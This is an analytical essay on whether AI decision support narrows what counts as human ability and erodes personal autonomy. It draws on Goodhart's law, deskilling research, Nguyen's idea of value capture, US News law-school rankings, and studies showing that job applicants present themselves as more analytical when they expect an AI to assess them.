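# Whether AI decision support narrows what counts as human ability, and what that means for personal autonomy

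## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Decision support is software that scores, ranks, predicts or advises while a person formally makes the decision. Banks use it on loan applications, hospitals on scans and employers on job candidates. Suppose a call centre installs software that scores agents by the number of calls they close in a day. The supervisor still decides who gets the bonus, but she looks at the score first. Within a few months the agents talk faster. New recruits learn to end a call within six minutes, and nobody teaches them to notice when a caller's hesitation means the stated problem is not the real one. After some years, an agent with that skill has no way of showing it and may no longer think of it as part of the job.

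The worry is that AI decision support narrows what counts as human ability to the abilities that are easy to score, and that people lose some autonomy in the process. Autonomy here means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. No single author has set out the whole argument, which combines the philosophy of metrics, research on lost skills and theories of autonomy. It has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

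1. Systems assess what people can record and compare. The call-centre software counts closed calls because the phone system logs them, and it has no entry for a hesitation that the agent noticed. To check this step for a given system, a researcher can list its inputs and set them beside what experienced practitioners say they attend to. The step fails for that system if its scores match the verdicts of good practitioners on the hard-to-describe parts of the work as well as on the countable parts.

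2. The outputs gain consequences. Sometimes a rule ties pay or admission to the score, and sometimes people just lean on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Labelling data is a long way from deciding a promotion, but the result suggests that advice can acquire weight without anyone ordering it. Supervisors who often overrule a score, and pay no price for doing so, would be evidence against this step.

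3. People adapt to the outputs. The cleanest evidence compares people who know that a system will assess them with similar people who do not. One such finding is the AI assessment effect: people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive on hearing that an AI will assess them. Adaptation need not be bad news. If scores rise and an independent check shows that the work has improved as well, people have simply got better at it.

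4. Institutions change their standards, and capacities that nobody assesses lose practice. These two changes can come apart. Changed standards leave traces in job advertisements, training budgets and promotion criteria. Lost practice shows up only when researchers test people without the tool, before and after its arrival, and compare them with people who never had it. Much of the evidence falls short of that. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking habits, but the respondents rated themselves, and the correlation leaves open whether the tools weaken the habit or people with less of the habit reach for the tools. An institution that spent the time it saved on the unassessed work would count against the step.

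5. People adopt the measure as their own aim and decide less by their own values. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for this is value capture. It is the hardest step to establish, because an agent who chases the score for the bonus and an agent who believes in the score behave alike for as long as the bonus lasts. Abolishing the bonus would separate them. If most agents went back to long, patient calls the week after, they had adapted to the measure without adopting it.

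A chain of plausible claims can be much less plausible than any one of them. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the earlier steps do harm even if the last one never happens. A company that has stopped teaching a useful skill has lost something, even if its staff don't judge themselves by the score.

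### Measurable proxies and Goodhart's law

A measurable proxy is an easily recorded quantity that stands in for something harder to assess, as step counts stand in for health. In the call centre, closed calls stand in for customers whose problems have been resolved. Nobody can run a large organisation without proxies, and many are good as long as little depends on them.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The invented figures below show how this can happen. Each agent spends 400 minutes a day on the phone.

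| Agent | Minutes per call | Calls closed | Share solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, before the bonus | 16 | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Middling, before the bonus | 10 | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| Fast, before the bonus | 8 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Middling, after the bonus | 5 | 80 | 30% | 24 |

Before the bonus, the number of closed calls is a perfect guide to the number of problems solved, because every agent solves four problems for every five calls. Then the company starts paying by the call, and the middling agent halves the length of her calls by hurrying difficult customers. She closes twice as many calls but solves a quarter fewer problems. A manager who still trusts the old ratio believes she solves 64 problems a day, but she solves 24. The fast agent works as before and still solves 40, but now ranks second in closed calls. Customers whose problems weren't solved call back, which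 gives everyone more calls to close.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimising for a metric goes wrong. The table shows two of them. Speed and success went together at first because skilled agents are quick, but making agents work faster doesn't make them more skilled (the causal variant). The agents also have aims of their own, and the bonus gives them a reason to look good on the metric (the adversarial variant). In a third, the extremal variant, the relation between metric and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails at values nobody had seen before.

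The remaining variant, the regressional one, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose that a test score equals true ability plus random error, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The expected ability of a candidate is then

expected ability above average = score above average × (variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of error)).

When ability and luck have equal variances, half of a candidate's distance from the average score reflects ability, on average. A candidate who scores 20 points above average is therefore expected to be only 10 points above average in ability, and an employer who hires the top scorers is selecting partly for luck.

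The law has a stronger effect when raising the score takes less effort than doing the thing it stands for. The effect is weaker for a typing test, which is difficult to do well on without typing quickly, than for a count of closed calls, because a worker can easily close a call without helping the caller.

### Redefinition, deskilling and deference

People who discuss AI and human ability often conflate three changes that require different evidence and remedies. For example, a taxi driver might have worked in one city for twenty years before their firm puts a navigation app in every car.

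The firm used to consider a driver good if she knew the streets, but now it considers her good if she arrives close to the time the app predicted. She can still do everything she could do before. This is redefinition, a change in the standard people or institutions use to decide who has a capacity.

Suppose instead she follows the app for five years, and when it fails one night, she cannot find the hospital. This is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do something unaided after help has replaced practice. Or suppose she knows a quicker way but follows the app anyway because arguing with passengers is tiresome. This is deference, which means handing over a decision she can still make.

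Switching the app off for a day distinguishes deskilling from deference, because a driver who was only deferring to the app can still find the hospital, while a deskilled driver can't. The test doesn't detect redefinition, which is visible in whom the firm hires and promotes. Practice may restore a lost skill, and a driver who defers may only need to know that she can overrule the screen without getting into trouble. Neither remedy helps a driver whose firm no longer values knowledge of the streets.

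These changes can also reinforce one another. Drivers who defer to an app for years don't practise finding their own way, and a firm that no longer values street knowledge has little reason to maintain it. *AI is killing choice and chance* (2021), an essay by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman in The Conversation, cites satellite navigation as a case of a native ability withering through reliance on a tool, though it gives no figures. The essay also says that people who would once have developed judgement in a job may now never get the chance, a loss that the word "deskilling" does not quite cover. A driver who learned the trade with the app never had the skill to lose, but if new drivers all learn that way, the city will eventually have no drivers who know its streets.

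Experiments on reliance need the same care. Bengio and colleagues use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information. The labelling experiment with 2,784 people is about this bias. One labelling task leaves little time to lose a skill, so a participant who lets a wrong suggestion stand has most likely deferred to it. It would take long studies to find out whether a thousand such sessions would weaken the skill.

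Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, make a similar distinction when discussing cognitive heteronomy, their term for willingly deferring to another instead of forming one's own judgement. They ask separately whether people defer in a way that is not autonomous and whether deferring impoverishes their capacity to direct their lives. The first question does not worry them much, because a person can decide, for good reasons and without pressure, to hand over a task, and may spend the time she gains on things that matter more to her. On the second, they follow the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks the answer depends on the task's place in a person's life and on how much she needs to be able to manage without help. Most people would lose little by forgetting how to plan a bus journey, but forgetting how to tell whether a source is trustworthy would affect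 almost everything else they do.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision a person's own. This matters here because the same call-centre agent can count as autonomous on one account but not on another.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the best-known account, on which people act autonomously when, on reflection, they endorse the desires that move them. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't fails this test. Laitinen and Sahlgren use the same smoker to explain a weakness of recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, products or posts. Such software typically infers from clicks what a person wants, but not what she would like to want. The agent who believes in her call score is a harder case because she does endorse it on reflection, but years of being scored have helped to form the standpoint from which she reflects. In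 John Christman's historical version of the account, autonomy therefore also depends on whether she would accept the value if she considered how she came to hold it.

Autonomy can usefully be split into competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to form and carry out informed judgements. Authenticity means acting on values that one would, on reflection, accept as one's own. Deskilling threatens competence. Value capture threatens authenticity and can leave competence untouched, since a person can skilfully pursue a goal she would not endorse on reflection. Deference need not harm either if she has chosen it freely and can take it back.

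The *International AI Safety Report*, which has the philosopher Carina Prunkl as one of its two lead writers, divides autonomy slightly differently. It pairs authenticity with agency, the opportunity and freedom to enact one's choices, and treats competence as supporting both. Hidden influence on what people value harms their authenticity even if all their options stay open, while a rule that takes a decision away from them harms their agency without changing their values. A government that wants to protect autonomy therefore needs different measures for each. Bengio and colleagues mention one experiment in which writing with a chatbot shifted the opinions people expressed, and those they actually held, towards the ones the chatbot suggested. Their authenticity may have been harmed even though they remained free to write whatever they liked.

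Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that autonomy depends on a person's options. She cannot lead a life of her own if she has nothing worthwhile to choose between. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that the range of options need only be sufficient. Two may be too few, but past some point further options add nothing. On this account, the effect of scoring on autonomy depends on the range of employers more than on any single one. A patient agent whose call centre rewards speed can look for work elsewhere, but if every call centre buys the same software, none will reward her patience, however clear she is about her own values.

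On relational accounts, being respected by other people is part of being autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept this and extend it to self-respect, since a person who is repeatedly told she can't decide for herself may come to believe it. On this view, a change in what counts as ability can harm autonomy directly, before anyone has lost a skill or adopted a new aim, because other people no longer recognise a person's ability to judge.

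Laitinen and Sahlgren combine these accounts into a model with six dimensions: a person's capacities, the duties those capacities impose on others, the respect she actually receives, her self-respect, the external resources she can draw on, and the exercise of her autonomy in real decisions. They also address how a machine could respect anybody, by comparing it to a clock, which ought to show the right time but has no duty to do so. Similarly, they argue, an AI system ought not to obstruct human autonomy, and the duties that follow fall on the people who design, sell and use it.

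They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's point that some restrictions matter more than others. Stopping at a red light hardly affects a person's autonomy, but a restriction on her religious practice affects it deeply. One can therefore learn little from the number of decisions people hand to software without knowing which decisions they are and whether people have reason to value making them, apart from the result.

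Researchers are still far from measuring these distinctions well. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and little evidence from studies that follow the same people over long periods.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest version of the argument that deals with computers is Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed statements back into questions. It troubled him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists took it for the beginning of automated therapy. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by a human life. He held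 that people ought not to give a computer the work of a judge or a therapist, even if it could do that work.

Weizenbaum also thought that such substitutions looked natural only because people had already begun to picture themselves as information processors. This is an early form of redefinition, in which the standard of human thought changes first and the machine then meets it. The book has no evidence about anyone's abilities before and after.

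Eisikovits and Feldman describe how the loss would happen. They start from Aristotle's view that practical judgement, the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation and act well, grows only through regular use. Managers exercise it when they decide whom to hire, which loan to approve or where to send police officers. If machines become "substitute judges" in such matters, a phrase from the essay in The Conversation, people lose the chance to learn to judge. Eisikovits and Feldman treat bias as a separate problem that better data and modelling might solve. People would still lose practice even if the algorithms turned out fairer than the managers. In a response to Eisikovits and Feldman, the philosophers Tsai and Ku are convinced by the argument that AI may undermine practical wisdom.

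The argument rests on some unproved premises. One is that judgement practised on loan applications carries over to the rest of life; if it doesn't, losing it would matter only at the bank. Another is that managers will hand their decisions over to the software, when they could instead form a view first and use the software to challenge it. Applicants' interests also count, and an applicant who would get a fairer answer from the software has little reason to accept a worse one so that a loan officer can keep in practice.

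In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), moves the problem from the workplace to society as a whole. He thinks a sudden takeover by a malicious machine is probably the wrong picture of failure. In the first half of his account, machine learning improves society's ability to "get what we can measure", and this leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. Progress is faster on measurable goals because trial and error on large amounts of data works well where feedback is quick and countable. It works well for persuading someone to vote for a candidate, for example, but much less well for helping that person find out whether the candidate deserves the vote.

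Christiano writes about who steers society and says little about individual skills. His post supports the claims that systems assess what people can record and that their outputs gain power, but it does not settle the later steps of the argument. A sceptic can add that governments and firms pursued bad metrics long before machine learning, and noticed and corrected some of them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the economic part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both reasons. One mechanism they describe, anticipatory disinvestment, bears directly on the loss of practice. Firms and individuals who expect AI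 to take over a task have less reason to learn or teach it, so training shrinks before the software is ready, and the shortage of trained people then makes the software more necessary.

If the argument is right, training in a skill should fall when people begin to expect automation, before there is proof that the automation works. Researchers could check this by looking at training budgets in occupations exposed to automation. If those budgets held steady until good systems arrived, the mechanism would look doubtful.

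Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss AI replacing people, though, whereas decision support keeps a person in the role. They connect the two through competition, arguing that a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that cede more control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. Anticipatory disinvestment does not depend on that assumption, because it requires only that people expect the progress, even if they are wrong.

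### Language models and the limits of the record

The argument began with systems that handled numbers and categories. An obvious objection is that language models can now read a transcript and assess its tone, its empathy or the quality of an argument. Instead of counting calls, the call-centre software can read the whole conversation and reward the agent who heard the customer's hesitation and asked about it. If "what algorithms can easily evaluate" now includes such things, the first step of the argument describes the software of ten years ago, and the steps that depend on it lose their support.

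A defender of the argument can reply that a language model still assesses only what someone has recorded. The transcript contains the agent's words, but not what she noticed and tactfully left unsaid, or whether the customer was all right a month later. The model therefore rates only the empathy that appears in text. This rating is another measurable proxy, and agents can easily raise it by learning a few sympathetic phrases, so Goodhart's law applies to it just as it does to a count of calls.

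The reply works, but it gives up some ground. A human supervisor does not see everything either. She sits in on a few calls a month, has favourites, and forgets. A model that reads every transcript may well catch good work that she would have missed, and then the software has widened what counts as ability in that office. The record is growing too, from text to voice and video, and with each extension the reply covers less. (The extension has its own price, since a worker who wants credit for her patience must let the company record more of what she does.)

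The claim that survives is comparative. It depends, in each case, on what the record leaves out that a competent person on the spot would have considered, and on whether the omission matters for the decision. If a customer calls about a lost password, the record probably leaves out nothing that matters. If she calls about a bill and is working up to saying that her husband has died, the record may leave out most of what the agent did well.

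## School rankings and step counters

In 1990 the magazine *US News & World Report* began publishing a yearly ranking of American law schools. The ranking uses surveys and a formula, not AI, but it is one of the clearest examples of how people can adopt a measure as their own aim, which is the last step of the argument.

The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland (2007), in *Fear of Falling*, drew mainly on 140 long interviews with deans, admissions staff, professors and other people in legal education. They also visited seven schools, briefly interviewed 92 prospective students at an admissions fair, followed an online forum for applicants for eight months, and analysed rankings and application figures from the 1990s and early 2000s. They chose their main interviewees for variety rather than at random, and sought out deans who liked the rankings. The interviews are therefore good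 evidence of what kinds of things happened in law schools, but weak evidence of how common each was.

### What the formula rewarded

In the mid-2000s a school's score had four parts.

| Part of the score | Weight | What went into it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | Survey ratings by legal academics (25%) and by practising lawyers and judges (15%) |
| Selectivity | 25% | New students' admission-test scores (12.5%) and grades (10%), and the share of applicants accepted (2.5%) |
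| Placement | 20% | Mostly the share of graduates in work, at graduation and nine months later; also the pass rate in the bar exam |
| Resources | 15% | Mostly spending per student; also the student–faculty ratio and the size of the library |

Nothing in the formula measured the quality of teaching, what a degree cost, or whether students were satisfied with it. The admission test, the LSAT, made up an eighth of the score. But when Klein and Hamilton analysed the ranking in 1998, the median LSAT score of a school's entering class accounted for 90% of the differences in rank. One reason may be that famous schools attract high scorers, so schools with high LSAT scores mostly do well in the reputation survey too. Schools also have more control over their median LSAT score than over the rest of the formula. A dean can raise it by offering money to applicants with high scores, but she can't do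 much to improve her school's reputation within a year.

Admissions staff told Sauder and Espeland that they had moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students who would raise the median. Four admissions deans at one fair agreed that merit scholarships had almost entirely replaced need-based ones. Some schools also cut class sizes to raise the median, and lost tuition fees as a result. Others spent heavily on brochures for people who might fill in the reputation survey. One dean found that his school's magazine cost over $100,000 a year and took up one employee's entire working time. Several deans threw such mailings away unread but kept sending their own because they were afraid to stop.

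Applicants from non-traditional backgrounds tend to score lower on the LSAT, so administrators who wanted a diverse class felt they had to trade diversity against their school's rank. Some schools with a distinct mission, such as training lawyers for poor communities, reported pressure to compromise it. In an interview with the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa, Sauder said that schools often respond to the numbers instead of what the numbers are supposed to represent, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

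The ranking also changed what counted as being good at a job. Admissions officers had once weighed an applicant's whole file, but they now often had to fill the last places in a class by the numbers alone. Work in admissions and career services came to include managing the school's rank, and other expertise in those offices lost standing. Every dean in the study hired in the previous three years said the school's rank had come up, openly or not, in the job interview. This is redefinition in the sense used earlier, because the admissions officers could presumably still read a file as well as ever, but their schools had less use for that skill.

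Hardly any of these people believed in the ranking. In 2005, 173 of 181 deans signed a public letter against it. They went along because students, employers, alumni and university presidents paid attention to it, and a fall could lose the school money and good applicants. One dean, whose school took chances on weaker applicants and sent its graduates into public service, told each new class he was proud to be in the bottom quarter. Sauder and Espeland noticed, from limited data, that newer deans were less hostile and tended to treat the ranking as a fact of life. Administrators may come to accept a measure simply because the people who remember working without it retire.

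### What applicants wanted

Perverse incentives explain most of what happened at law schools, but Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, thinks the applicants' case is different. He says they used to choose by reading about a school's mission, visiting it and talking to people. Because schools pursued different things, choosing made them ask what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants took it for granted that the aim was to get into the "best" school. Drawing on Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), he reports that most students seemed to care about rank itself, not just what it could get them.

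Accounts of life before the ranking probably make it sound better than it was. *Fear of Falling* relies largely on the memories of admissions staff, who recalled that applicants used to ask whether a school was a good match and now asked where it was rated. There were also rankings before the magazine's, contrary to Nguyen's account. Two academics published a list of the top nine law schools in the 1970s, and one dean insisted that everybody had always known which schools had a good name. The magazine replaced a loose, shared sense of reputation with an exact public ranking of every accredited school.

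There is better evidence that this order influenced applicants. Sauder and Espeland compared changes in rank with changes in applications, controlling for other characteristics of the schools. Within the top 50, a school that moved up one place received 19 more applications on average, and a slightly larger share of the students it accepted chose to enrol. Schools that drew more applications from the strongest students also tended to rank higher later, so a small and perhaps meaningless rise in rank could create the difference in quality it was supposed to reflect.

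Prospective students at the admissions fair rated the ranking's influence on their choice at an average of 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated friends (2.35) and parents (2.18) as less influential, but other guidebooks (3.01) as nearly as influential. These ratings don't suggest that the ranking had taken over the students' decisions, although students might not notice if it had.

A student can also be influenced by a ranking without being captured by it. In another set of interviews, which Sauder and Espeland reanalysed, students at a leading law school said they paid attention to rank largely because they expected employers to. Their expectation was reasonable. In a 2004 survey of 221 law firm representatives, 72% said that rankings had affected how they saw law schools. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin has argued that the list would be useful even if its formula were worthless, because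 it helps good students and good employers find each other. A student who reasons like this is using the ranking for her own ends. A few minutes' talk at a fair can't show how many students reasoned this way and how many had simply come to want the higher number.

### From proxy to value

In Nguyen's best-known example, a relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they put steps first because they had a clear number for them and nothing comparable for art or friendship, not because they had decided steps mattered more. The story is second-hand, and the friends may simply not have wanted to see an opera, but most readers will know somebody like them.

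He defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer them an explicit version of such a value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. They take over that version unchanged, and it dominates their reasoning in that part of life.

The third condition excludes many cases. Suppose a woman wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after years at a desk. That goal is hard to act on during a busy day, so she aims for 10,000 steps. She keeps the target if she feels better after a few months, and otherwise drops it or adds something to it. Nguyen regards this as controlled use of a proxy, because the woman still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. The same is true of a future immigration lawyer who wants the influence a high-ranking school would give her, but will accept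 a lower-ranked one for better training in activism.

Nguyen calls complete capture "wholesale capture". For example, someone enters a profession for the joy of it, ends up caring only about the money, and would say so. He suspects that another form, application capture, is just as common. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, and mean it. But she judges an article's success by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well. Her stated values haven't changed, but she now uses these metrics to judge whether she is living up to them.

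This makes capture difficult to study. A survey that asks people what they value won't reveal it in the academic, and she may not notice it herself. A researcher would have to look at choices where the stated value and the metric conflict, such as the choice between a dull paper that a leading journal would take and a better one that it wouldn't. Controlled use and application capture can look the same for months, because they differ only in whether the person checks the number against the value when the time comes. Nguyen has met many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both.

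Groups can be captured as well. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it warned at length that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen follows, governments mostly ignored the warning and worked hard to climb the list, although doing so brought no money or other concrete reward. The case resembles the call centre after the bonus has gone, though governments may still have gained prestige from a higher rank.

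Nguyen draws on his work on games to explain why people let a metric guide them even when nobody pays them to. In ordinary life, people often can't tell whether they have achieved what they care about, or even say exactly what it is. In a game, they are relieved to know what to aim at and how well they are doing. A metric brings some of the same relief to work or exercise, but people can't put it away at the end of the evening as they can a game. A shared metric also saves explanation. A climber can tell a stranger his grade more easily than he can explain why a particular way of climbing a rock makes him happy. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) covers scoring in both games and institutions.

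### Why a measure you chose can still harm you

People buy Fitbits because they want the push, so it isn't obvious that they lose any autonomy. In the abstract of his preprint of *Value Capture*, Nguyen describes deliberation about the exact form of one's values as a central part of autonomy, which captured people outsource. In a footnote to the published paper, he says he gave up an earlier explanation of the harm as a violation of autonomy after reading the literature on relational autonomy, much of it by feminist philosophers who doubt that anyone forms their values alone. He now thinks a better version of that explanation may be possible, but he bases his argument on how well a value fits the person who holds it.

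The argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people arrive at their goals. They try a goal for a while, notice whether it leaves them interested or bored, and adjust it, rather than deducing their goals from a general idea of happiness. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable, though another climber might have thrived on it. He began looking for elegant climbs instead and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home from his trips restored.

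An institution can't adjust its measures like this, and it has good reasons not to. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the district could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add acres up and compare them, but he can't tell from the number whether a family can live there. Large organisations need measures like the acre, which mean the same thing to people who have never met and know nothing of each other's circumstances, so they strip out the details that would make a value suit one person and not another.

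Someone who adopts such a measure unchanged is therefore living by a value that was never adjusted to her, and she has stopped adjusting it herself. Her consent doesn't solve this problem, because she consented to the measure as it stands. Nguyen compares the measure to a phone's licence agreement, which the user can accept or refuse but can't edit. A Fitbit user likewise has no say in what the device counts as a step.

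So far, this argument is about living well. It explains why ready-made values tend to suit people badly, but it gives no reason to object if a wise guardian or a piece of software used thorough knowledge of a person to supply her with values that fitted perfectly. Many people would still feel that she had lost something. Explaining that loss requires a further claim about autonomy, and the most promising is that governing one's own life includes being able to keep revising one's values.

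On this view, outside influences on people's values are not harmful in themselves. Someone who learns to love music through a friend has changed for the better, and can change again. The harm comes when something stops people from revising their values further. John Stuart Mill argued for free speech partly because people have often been wrong about what is right or worthwhile, and should leave themselves room to discover their mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a person's own aims in life.

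A metric can keep people from revising their values without forbidding anything, because what people value directs what they notice. A student who aims at her grade average pays attention to whatever raises it. She avoids a course in which she might do badly, and so never learns that she would have loved it. Nguyen explores this effect in other work as "value collapse", in which an explicit value makes it easy to dismiss anything that might compete with it. This threatens authenticity because, however often the student reflects on her values, she lacks the experiences that might have changed her mind.

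A measure doesn't always narrow attention. A runner who counts her steps but asks herself every three months whether running still suits her may notice more than one who never counted anything. Trial and error also works better for some choices than for others. A climber can try a new aim every weekend, but most people choose a law school once and find out whether it suits them after they have enrolled. If the ranking harms applicants by keeping them from revising their aims, it must do so mainly before they choose, by making visits and long conversations seem unnecessary. An administrator who looked after students told Sauder and Espeland about an "unhappiness factor" among those who had picked a school for its rank or its scholarship and forgotten their other values. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Nguyen's argument predicts.

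### What can be said for the numbers

A critic may ask why a value from a magazine should be worse than one from a parent or a church, since nobody invents their values from nothing. Nguyen agrees that people get their values from others. A friend talked him into jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved exactly what she loved. What matters is whether people can adjust a value after they receive it. This answers the objection, but it also extends the worry beyond Nguyen's examples, because a strict church or an ambitious parent may leave less room for adjustment than a Fitbit, which the wearer can take off.

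Writing the metric yourself doesn't help much either. Nguyen once joined colleagues in the humanities who wanted to defend their departments against budget cuts. They needed demands that a changing set of representatives could track for years, so they settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to ask for creative work from new staff, but nobody knew how to count it. He calls this value swamping. The group chose its own targets but left out whatever it couldn't express in terms that everyone across the university would understand.

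The defence from weakness of will is harder to answer. People who use step counters or language apps with points often know what they want to do but can't get themselves to do it. If the points motivate them, they act more on their own values than they did before. Nguyen accepts that this happens and doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. He thinks people see the benefits clearly but overlook that they get the motivation only by giving up control over the details. How much they lose depends on what they would have done otherwise. Nguyen avoided most exercise for the first two decades of his life because he pictured it as pounding a treadmill to burn calories, a view he held without using a Fitbit. Someone in that position who doesn't count steps may not exercise at all, let alone explore many sports.

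Rankings also gave outsiders information that insiders had kept to themselves. In the interview *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, Espeland and Sauder told Henry Farrell that rankings rose because they appealed to prospective students and parents, who could easily use the comparative information. Applicants with no lawyers in the family had the most to gain from it. Fewer than 5% of the administrators in *Fear of Falling* thought the ranking had done good on the whole, but their reasons were sensible. One of them said that a dean used to be able to pontificate about how great his programme was, and that the numbers had made it harder to fool people. Even some critics admitted that they should have been asking all along where their graduates ended up.

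Nguyen does not object to using a ranking as information, but he warns that people trust numbers more than they should, partly because numbers are easy to take in and people tend to believe what they take in easily. He also doubts that a better formula would solve the problem. However carefully the makers of a ranking of every school choose its criteria, they have to treat every applicant as wanting the same things.

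Having several competing rankings might work better than improving a single one. Sauder and Espeland interviewed administrators at business schools, which five or six influential publications rank using quite different formulas. They found much of the same scheming and shifting of money, but small changes in rank mattered less, schools had more control over their reputations, and the deans were noticeably calmer. An applicant who finds a school near the top of one list and far down another has to ask which list measures what she wants. But Sauder and Espeland worry that more rankings would also strengthen the idea that ranking is the proper way to hold a school to account.

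Nguyen himself proposes what he calls value federalism. Some aims, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, need a target that millions of people share, and the loss of detail is worth it. Others, such as enjoying music or running a family, gain little from a common standard. Choosing a law school fits neither group neatly, because legal training is a personal matter that leads into a shared job market.

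### The law schools withdraw

Yale Law School had held first place since 1990. In November 2022 it announced that it would stop giving the magazine data. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of schools followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving aid to students who needed it. Admissions staff had told Sauder and Espeland much the same fifteen years earlier.

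Law schools that refused to supply data stayed on the list. *US News* ranked them using figures that schools have to publish anyway, and it changed the formula to give less weight to reputation surveys and admission scores and more to jobs and bar results. Schools then moved up and down more sharply than before. Law schools had also withheld data in the rankings' early years, and the magazine filled the gaps with its own estimates, which were almost always low. Dental schools refused together, and their boycott worked.

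The withdrawals are weak evidence that anyone's aims have changed. They are public statements about values, and in application capture, people go on making admirable statements while deciding by the metric. Yale also risked little by refusing, since almost all applicants already know it is a good law school. Even a return to need-based scholarships would be hard to interpret now, because the new formula gives schools less reason to spend scholarship money on applicants with high test scores. It would be stronger evidence if a school gave up something the formula still rewards, for instance by admitting promising students who are likely to fail the bar exam on their first attempt, and kept doing so after its rank fell.

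## Job applicants assessed by AI

Unlike law school deans, who could read the formula that ranked their schools, a job applicant usually has no way to learn how an employer's software will assess her, so she has to guess what it rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people tend to guess that AI favours analytical people over intuitive ones, and so describe themselves as more analytical. This is called the AI assessment effect.

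The evidence comes from 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a game-based test from Equalture, a recruitment software company. Equalture hadn't told them who would assess the test. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, which means suspicion accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how much people said they had adjusted.

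### How people describe themselves to a machine

For a pilot study, the researchers advertised on the freelancing website Upwork for someone to plan a real event. They posted the job twice, changing only whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). In the final sample of 278, the average rating was 4.41 when an AI would assess them and 4.02 when a human would.

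Psychologists often express such a gap as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. Here *d* is 0.25. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, an applicant picked at random from the AI group would have a higher analytical self-rating than one picked from the human group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

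The pilot can't show that the AI assessor caused the gap. The researchers alternated their invitations between the two jobs but couldn't guarantee random assignment, and only 354 of the 1,861 freelancers they invited applied. Perhaps analytical freelancers minded an AI assessor less, so more of them applied. The researchers also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which practically invites tailored answers.

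Study 1 solved the problem of assignment by randomly splitting 513 people into two halves. All of them imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Half were told that an AI would assess them, and the other half expected a human. People who expected the AI agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically", with a *d* of 0.44. This means that a random person from the AI group would score higher than a random person from the human group about 62 times in 100. The AI group also agreed less with statements such as "I would go by what felt good to me", by about as much. The two groups still overlapped heavily, and nobody had anything to gain because the college didn't exist.

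Four similar studies found effects between 0.22 and 0.72. In Study 2, whose 1,166 participants came from a sample matching the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, the effect was 0.30. It was stronger among younger people but didn't clearly depend on how much people knew about AI, how they felt about it or how often they used it, so better general knowledge of AI may not remove the effect.

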